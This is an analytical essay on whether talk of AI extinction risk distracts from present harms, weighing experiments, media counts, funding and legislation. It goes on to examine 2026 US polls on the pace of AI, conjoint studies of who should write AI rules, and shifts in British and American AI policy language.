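Critics of the AI industry often say that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Her article appeared in The Intercept two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were uniting against AI's existing harms, with bans on AI in classrooms and mass opposition to data centres.

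Lennard's argument does not depend on a plot or on what the executives believe, since a sincere warning can be just as convenient as a false one. Alexander dismisses the idea that "every inch of newspaper space devoted to human extinction is one less inch" for plagiarism and water use, but his evidence concerns whether the companies' leaders are sincere. That does not answer Lennard, because sincere warnings can also crowd out other subjects.

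Academic critics have made similar arguments since 2023, when *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. They thought such talk encouraged countries to race and let a few executives and technologists dominate the debate. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whose work *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested that this might happen because institutions have limited attention and people copy one another in deciding what deserves it. In the strongest version of the argument, companies also benefit when attention goes to a danger for which nobody can yet sue them.

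The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can mean four things: that it makes the public less worried about those harms, takes up space in the news, diverts research money, or uses up lawmakers' time. Growing attention to present harms does not by itself disprove any of these, because attention might have grown faster without talk of extinction.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi tested the first claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's catastrophic risks, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York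 Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style or political slant.

In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then worried that these answers mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be if they happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

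The table gives the effects of reading the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
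| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

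The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The only rating that fell was for the impact of immediate risks in the second experiment, by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment is better evidence because it was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found a small rise, and its figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. However, it included no British participants, so an effect on British people remains possible.

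Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they expected both kinds of risk to have about the same impact.

Random assignment allows a conclusion about cause and effect. If a poll found that readers of extinction stories cared little about biased hiring software, the stories might not be the reason, because people who find bias dull may prefer to read about extinction. When people are assigned headlines at random, the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Any later difference comes from the headlines or from chance, and the statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

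But reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. By 2024 the participants had already lived through the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023, so a few more headlines may have added little. The control group also makes it harder to detect whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, which readers then never learn about. The experiments show that extinction headlines do not push out worries people already have, but they cannot show which worries people would have acquired from the missing stories. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

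Lennard's own examples also count against the first claim, that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. Opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms grew during more than three years of prominent extinction warnings, although the warnings may have slowed that growth. This claim is the best tested of the four, and it is probably false.

### Space in the news

People can keep worrying about something they no longer hear much about. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used the sudden arrival of Covid-19 to study this in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. This supports the critics' best reply to Hoes and Gilardi, that newsrooms and parliaments have limited agendas even if people's capacity for concern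 is not limited in the same way.

Extinction has never dominated the news as Covid-19 did. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles about AI's negative effects, compared with about 25 percent for economic risks, 13.6 percent for privacy and 13.0 percent for discrimination. If every article on existential risk had covered discrimination instead, discrimination's share would have risen to at most about 20 percent. That would have been a substantial gain, but the calculation assumes that each article replaced one about discrimination, when it could equally have replaced one about an AI product or a subject unrelated to AI.

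Lennard's complaint fits environmental damage better, since very few of the articles covered it. Right-wing outlets, which covered existential risk the most, mentioned the environment in only 0.7 percent of their articles, compared with 2.4 percent in left-wing outlets. The outlets' politics are a more likely explanation for this gap than existential risk crowding out environmental coverage.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), based on a close reading of opinion pieces and similar texts in Sweden, found more emphasis on short-term risks after the release of ChatGPT and little discussion of long-term ones.

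Internet searches are another measure of attention. A widely cited analysis, posted on a forum for effective altruists in late 2023, examined Google searches along with new policies, Twitter followers, grants and parallels with environmentalism. The writer worked in AI governance and felt closer to people worried about extinction than to their critics. Searches for leading critics of present harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or rose after extinction became a major topic in spring 2023. Several of these critics, including Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

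The same analysis used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The author said that the model probably left out other influences and that each of the five indicators was weak on its own.

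All this evidence predates the autumn of 2026, when the claim about news space was most likely to be true. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, complained that the press had spent weeks on "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish", but he did not count articles, and no published count seems to cover those weeks. The claim is therefore weak for 2022 to 2024 and untested for the period Lennard was writing about.

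### Research money

People worried about catastrophic risks now have far more philanthropic money than critics of present harms. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, lists 11 funders whose totals come to roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Many of these figures are guesses, some money is counted twice, and "AI safety" also includes work on subjects such as cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

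The largest comparable effort on AI's effects on society is Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations. In October 2025, they pledged $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, according to *MacArthur's $500M Humanity AI Bet* (Klein, 2026). The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards from their shared fund, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and Gebru's institute, DAIR. The foundations also make separate grants, so the funding gap is smaller than these totals suggest.

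Even with a large gap, money has been diverted only if it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, and if its donors stopped fearing AI, they would probably give more to its other causes rather than to DAIR. Funding for present harms has also grown since 2023. In August of that year, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.1 million to DAIR and $1.3 million to the Algorithmic Justice League. That November, well before the Humanity AI pledge, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

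Funding could still draw people away from work on present harms. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, argues that bodies devoted to AI ethics attract "many of the brightest minds" who might otherwise work on enforceable rules. Mulgan criticises ethics centres as well as work on model safety, so the objection is to research that leads to no law, whichever danger it concerns. A good test would follow researchers or funders who changed subject and record what they gave up. Without one, the evidence shows that work on present harms is heavily outspent, but not that fear of extinction diverted its funding.

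### Lawmakers' time

The opposite view is that worries about AI reinforce one another. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the distraction argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who want self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians focusing on future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found the argument largely unsupported. They suggest that a danger as large as extinction leads people to consider many routes to disaster, which strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

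Uuk works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, and the paper relies partly on the 2023 forum analysis. But Narayanan, who had warned in 2023 that a focus on rogue AI could strengthen the powerful, came to a similar view. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, he said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often helped each other in policy debates, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

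Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may help people who apply for loans but do nothing to prevent extinction. A legislature with time for only one bill would then have to choose which problem to address.

American states have mostly legislated on present harms. By 1 July 2026, more than half of them had together passed over 100 AI laws, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Chatbots were the largest category, with close to 100 bills in 34 states and at least a dozen new laws, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes separate bills on health care, mental health and employment, as well as others on the most advanced models. In 2025, too, states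 most often passed measures on health care, chatbots and protections for innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*.

In Congress, present harms have competed for attention with national security rather than extinction. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from annual defence bills and concerned national security.

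A broader comparison gives the critics more support. Researchers at MIT used a language model to classify about 1,000 governance documents, most of them American federal proposals, by the risks they covered. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* lists environmental harm, the centralisation of power, and economic and cultural devaluation among the least covered. These are central concerns of people who stress present harms. However, the most covered subjects were security flaws, governance failures, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency. Extinction is not among them, so attention to it is unlikely to be the main reason these concerns are neglected.

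Counting laws does not measure how much time legislators spent on each subject or how strong the laws are. The critics have a stronger case about international meetings, where governments can discuss only a few subjects. At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, which they thought other international processes and national governments could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues consider this focus normal and compare it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. Mulgan sees Bletchley as a prime example of distraction, because model testing took the place of legislation there. This account of British policy is plausible, but proving it would require showing that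 ministers would otherwise have introduced a law.

Britain's House of Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but it said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The claim about lawmakers is therefore wrong for American states, unproven for Congress and Britain, and partly right for the summit. A political bargain could make it right for the United States as a whole. Brennen notes that the Trump administration and members of Congress have been trying to stop or limit new state AI laws. If Congress passed a law on catastrophic risks that also overrode state rules on chatbots and hiring, people would lose protection from present harms even if they worried about those harms as much as ever.

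## Which solutions, and which rule-makers, does the public accept?

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. Three national polls appeared within about a month of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and all three found that the public wanted more caution. But they give different impressions of what people fear and how drastic a remedy they would accept. Much of the difference comes from how the pollsters asked their questions.

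### Survival, jobs and misuse

The first of the three, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, came out on 18 September and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

Quinnipiac University questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, for a headline figure of 73 percent. But "could potentially" covers even remote risks, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still be somewhat concerned.

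Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most people had some fear for human survival, but only 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents, while 52 percent worried more about humans. Similarly, many AI researchers in the surveys gave extinction a real chance, but few named it as their main worry.

That question did not include unemployment as an answer option. In the third poll, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about it separately. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, and about as many said the same of protecting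 workers (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*).

Concern about jobs was high before the autumn's warnings. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 65 percent expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the United States and 18 percent expected an increase. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten respondents expected AI to cut jobs.

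People seem to hold these worries at the same time. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Associated Press story in Fortune, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots set out to kill everybody.

### How the available answers shape the result

Several organisations have asked Americans how fast AI should develop. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters from the previous December. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a survey in October 2025. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026)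 reports another question from Quinnipiac's September poll, about safety and innovation.

| Poll | What people could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Fortune) | AI is developing too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | One of four options for what companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
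| Quinnipiac, September 2026 (International Business Times) | Safety matters more, or staying at the forefront of innovation does | 81%, 14% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds |

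Pew and AP-NORC asked the most similar questions, and almost the same share chose "too quickly" or "too fast," but the other answers differ. Sixteen percent told Pew they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers. People without a firm view may pick the middle answer when a pollster doesn't offer "not sure" as an option. If so, the 27 percent who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right include many such people. Opinion may also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

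The figures for stopping AI development differ much more. Only 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop the development of powerful systems, about half the share that supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose only one option, and those who wanted caution could choose slowing down instead. In the institute's survey, nearly three quarters of respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares total well over 100 percent, so many people must have supported both a pause and slow development, although a government could not do both at once. A campaigner could honestly cite the institute's survey to support a pause, as could an AI company citing Quinnipiac's to support going on more slowly.

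Combining different poll answers into one figure can also mislead. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, says that nearly eight in ten people in Quinnipiac's poll favoured slowing or stopping AI development. That group would include both Eli Lifland, who wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, and someone satisfied with Anthropic's six-week delay.

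Rivalry with China looks less important to the public when people have to give something up for it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69 percent agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal notes that the poll doesn't show how people would rank this against safety. When Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and staying ahead, only two in ten chose staying ahead. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as extremely or very important, placing it below human control, jobs, the environment and the economy. A politician who quotes only the 69 percent will make a slowdown seem less popular than it is.

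Some survey questions also suggest the danger to respondents. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), commissioned by a campaign group, asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or to blackmail users. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. Someone worried only about fraud would also have answered yes, so the result does not show that 63 percent expected AI to help build a nuclear weapon. The examples may also have made some people think of dangers they had not considered before.

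### Compulsory rules, but from whom?

Wording matters less when people consider whether AI companies should have to follow any rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Mentioning slower development should have reduced support, but the question left out other drawbacks, such as higher prices.

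The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll by a group that campaigns for stricter rules. The poll compared mandatory safety and security standards with several alternatives, and voters preferred the standards every time. The option of no regulation always lost, and the least popular proposal was for federal law to override state AI laws. The group has an interest in such results, but they are consistent with Quinnipiac's.

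The day before Quinnipiac published its findings, President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments. Quinnipiac had finished its interviews two days before the announcement, so respondents were not judging the agreement. It also did not ask them to compare voluntary assessments with compulsory ones. The 86 percent figure still suggests that a voluntary scheme would have to work well to satisfy most people.

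Few people trust the leaders of AI companies to set the rules. Only 3 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust in them, 21 percent had some, and 45 percent had none. Politicians do little better. Labow reports that 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent said neither could be trusted to do a good job, so neither party owns the problem in Gusfield's sense.

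In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people most often said that international scientific organisations should determine the development of very advanced AI, followed by national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. Scientists appeal to people partly because few have seen them govern, and a scientific body with the power to block a product would soon face opposition. The Fox News poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI. People seem to find it easier to reject self-regulation than to agree on a replacement.

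### Does the author of a rule affect its acceptance?

An ordinary poll cannot easily show whether people care who makes a rule, because different rule-makers tend to make different rules. People who prefer government rules to company rules may do so only because they expect government rules to be stricter.

A conjoint experiment separates the effect of who writes a rule from the effect of its purpose by mixing these features at random. In an invented example, a town needs cycling rules. Either the council or a cycling club could write them, and the purpose could be either safer streets or faster journeys. A researcher shows people random pairs of the four possible proposals and asks which they prefer. The council's safety rules win 58 percent of the time, the club's safety rules 54 percent, the council's speed rules 46 percent and the club's speed rules 42 percent. On average, the council's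 proposals win 52 percent of the time and the club's 48 percent. Each author appears equally often with each purpose, so the four-point gap measures the effect of who wrote the rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in seven countries. They ran the survey in December 2025, before the incidents and warnings of summer 2026. The purpose of each proposal was either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either "government authorities" or "technology firms" would develop the rule, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The researchers first described the benefits and risks of AI in each field at similar length.

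A proposal's purpose mattered most. Proposals for safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. People also preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but each of these gaps was only about three points.

The method understates how often people chose safety over another purpose, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. Removing those pairs by calculation suggests that people chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time when purposes differed. When the proposals had different authors, people chose the government's about 53 percent of the time. Both majorities are much smaller than the 81 to 14 in Quinnipiac's poll, even though Americans were among those who favoured safety most. Quinnipiac's respondents had only one thing to weigh, whereas participants in a conjoint experiment may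 care about another feature or choose carelessly. About 39 percent of Lundgren and Tallberg's participants failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

The small average effect of the author hides large differences between countries.

| Country | Support for regulating AI (1–7) | Purpose | Author | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
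| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

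Chinese participants leaned towards safety, but not by enough to rule out chance. The result for India is also uncertain. The paper's main text treats the preference for safety there as real, but its supplement describes it as just short of statistical significance. The online sample in India also included few people with little education, so the researchers gave their answers more weight, and one person could count as much as 17 average participants.

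Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept rules from companies more readily in countries where the state is less able to govern complex technology, perhaps including Brazil and South Africa. They also suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to share authority with other countries because they have more to lose. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

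Who people want to make the rules also depends on where AI is used. Across all countries, participants had no clear preference between government and company rules for the workplace, though those in Brazil and South Africa slightly preferred company rules. Participants wanted governments to make the rules for policing and warfare. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's choices most obviously endanger others. This fits a common-sense idea of legitimacy, that people accept rules from whoever already runs an activity unless it involves force.

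Participants saw the three fields in random order. According to the supplement, their preference for government was about four points stronger in the second field they saw than in the first, and about three points stronger in the third than in the first. The average across all three was only about three points, so there can have been almost no preference for government in the first. Perhaps people did not think much about who was writing the rule until the repeated questions drew their attention to it. If so, the author of a real AI law may matter more than a three-point average suggests during a long public fight, when campaigners and journalists keep asking who wrote the bill.

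Educated, well-paid professionals gave about nine points more weight to whether the government wrote the rules, and about eight points less to safety, than people with none of these advantages did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. But most legislators, journalists and AI experts belong to the professional group, and they may overestimate how much everyone else cares who writes the rules.

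The most popular of the eight possible combinations was an international safety rule written by governments, which Lundgren and Tallberg compare to the EU's AI Act. The least popular was a national rule for innovation written by technology firms, which they say resembles the American approach. They conclude that several major powers are out of step with citizens. The comparison is rough, because real laws rarely aim only at innovation, and politicians who favour light regulation usually say that it will keep people safe too. Participants rated even the least popular features above the middle of a seven-point scale, which suggests that they would tolerate most arrangements they liked less.

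The experiment also leaves out some of the most likely rule-makers. Participants could not choose courts, an independent agency or the scientific organisations that did well in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and they were not told which government or firm would write the rule. An American who prefers "government authorities" to "technology firms" might feel differently about an agency whose head answers to a president they distrust.

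### Would another message or messenger change people's minds?

The person who argues for a rule may not be the one who writes it. A conjoint experiment that varies whether a government or a company writes the rule therefore cannot show whether people would support a slowdown more if Geoffrey Hinton proposed it than if Dario Amodei did. To find out, researchers would have to show randomly chosen groups the same proposal, attributed to a different person in each group.

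Research on other subjects suggests that Amodei's position could help him as well as hurt him. In a 1978 study, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that speakers were more persuasive when they argued against the position their audience expected from someone with their background. The head of an AI company who asks for limits on AI seems to do this. But a listener who thinks the limits would help Anthropic won't be surprised by the request, and the low trust in AI leaders suggests that many listeners are suspicious from the start.

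A safety law closely tied to one party's leader could lose supporters who now agree with its aims. In experiments published in 2012, the political scientist Stephen Nicholson found that people turned against a policy after learning that the other party's leader supported it, while support from their own party's leader had little effect. Americans have not yet divided sharply by party over the goal of controlling AI. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans made human control and protecting workers a priority. They differed more on speed, as 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly.

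Changing what people believe about a danger is also different from changing which policies they support. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who believes that could support a ban, want America to build the technology first, or conclude that nothing can be done.

In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some messages told a story, and others offered expert information. Legislators were about as likely to engage with the story as with the expert information, for instance by clicking on a link. This is evidence that technical authority is not the only way to get legislators' attention, though clicking on a link doesn't show how they would vote on a bill.

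Even an effective message may be offset by an opposing one or lose its effect over time. Druckman and the political scientist Dennis Chong showed people competing arguments on subjects such as limits to urban growth. In a 2007 article, they reported that equally strong arguments from opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving people close to the view their own values favoured. In experiments published in 2010, they spread the arguments over several weeks. Many participants followed whichever argument they had seen most recently, because the effect of the first had faded.

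Americans in 2026 heard arguments for slowing down from Amodei and Coxon, and arguments for racing ahead from Trump. If Chong and Druckman's results apply to AI, public opinion should have moved less than the amount of publicity would suggest. Some of the polls fit that prediction. In September, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite the July incidents and heavy publicity about extinction. But opposition to a new data centre in people's own community rose from 65 to 72 percent. Claims Journal attributes the backlash to electricity prices, so people may be judging the technology by their bills as well as by the news.

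But a question about daily life is a poor measure of fear of extinction, and with no comparison group of Americans who missed all the news, nobody can know what opinion would have been without it. Attitudes can also shift over a longer period. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

### Do fear and distrust make people want regulation?

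Lundgren and Tallberg report that people who see AI as a high risk support regulation more than others do and more strongly prefer safety to innovation. The preference for safety is also stronger among people who find AI's effects unpredictable or expect it to harm them personally. A natural reading is that fear creates demand for rules. If so, whoever persuades the public that AI is dangerous also builds support for regulating it.

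The survey does not establish that seeing AI as risky leads people to want rules for it, because Lundgren and Tallberg could randomly assign the features of the proposals but not people's fears. Someone who already dislikes large companies may want to regulate them all and therefore be readier to believe that their products are dangerous. A third factor could also produce both attitudes. For example, a woman whose employer has replaced half her team with software might come to see AI as risky and to want rules for it, without either opinion causing the other.

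Trust is more complicated still, because it could affect support for regulation in both directions. People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want them supervised. But people who think good rules already exist have a reason to trust the companies, much as passengers trust an airline they know nothing about. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, but only 43 percent thought existing laws were adequate. Gillespie and colleagues treat confidence in laws and other safeguards as a source of trust in AI, rather than distrust as a source of demand for laws.

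If both effects exist, they could partly hide each other in a survey taken at one moment. This may be why Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and general support for regulating AI. But on the question of who should write the rules, people who trusted technology firms preferred government less strongly than others did, though they still slightly preferred it.

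People can want their government to regulate AI without trusting it. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and general support for regulation. In April 2025, Pew reported that most Americans feared the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and that most also had little or no confidence it could regulate AI effectively. A government could therefore be wrong to read support for regulation as confidence in its ability to regulate.

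People who are more familiar with AI still seem to want rules for it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who could answer three factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, but that people are much less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. These are again correlations, and people may learn about AI because it worries them.

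Researchers could separate cause from effect by questioning the same people repeatedly. If those who became more worried after the July 2026 incidents began to support stricter rules only later, that would be evidence that fear came first. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly vary the information people receive about a risk and ask them some weeks later which laws they would accept and from whom.

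## Does the prevailing account decide what governments do?

Most Americans wanted compulsory safety standards for AI companies in September 2026, but their government settled for voluntary ones, so public opinion alone explains little of that decision. Official accounts of AI might explain more, because the officials who give the speeches also sign the orders. One way to check is to compare what governments said about AI between 2023 and 2026 with what they did. Governments can easily change a slogan, but they usually need a law before they can inspect a company or block its product.

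### From "Safety" to "Impact"

Britain hosted the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU declared there that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice president, said in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

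The tone did change, but none of these declarations was binding, so dropping the word "safety" did not repeal anything. The most durable product of the Bletchley summit was a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which governments there commissioned and Yoshua Bengio led. A new edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit, with "Safety" still in its title.

One legal change coincided with the new tone. During the Paris summit, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. The withdrawal fits an account in which rules are the main obstacle to progress, but the Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal, which had been stuck since 2022, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

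### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, and both renamed them in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and they gave it a new team to study criminal misuse. It continued to test the most capable models and still had no power to compel companies. People who worry about discrimination therefore lost more than people who fear catastrophe, who lost little, so Oldenburg and Papyshev's praise for the institute's work on bias seems somewhat generous.

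In June 2025 the American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. Yet it continued its main activity, examining models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to this in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

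Testing before release also survived in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access to advanced models. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The framework for these reviews was voluntary, and the administration kept it confidential. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies objected to the secrecy and asked Trump to publish the framework.

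The clearest case of language and law changing together came in January 2025. President Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had led to a requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later he issued another, making it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). But the Republican platform had promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign, so the election may explain both changes.

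### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the term for everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, not only for hypothetical systems that far surpass people. Giella (2026) quotes the legal definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it would seem to include ordinary spam filters.

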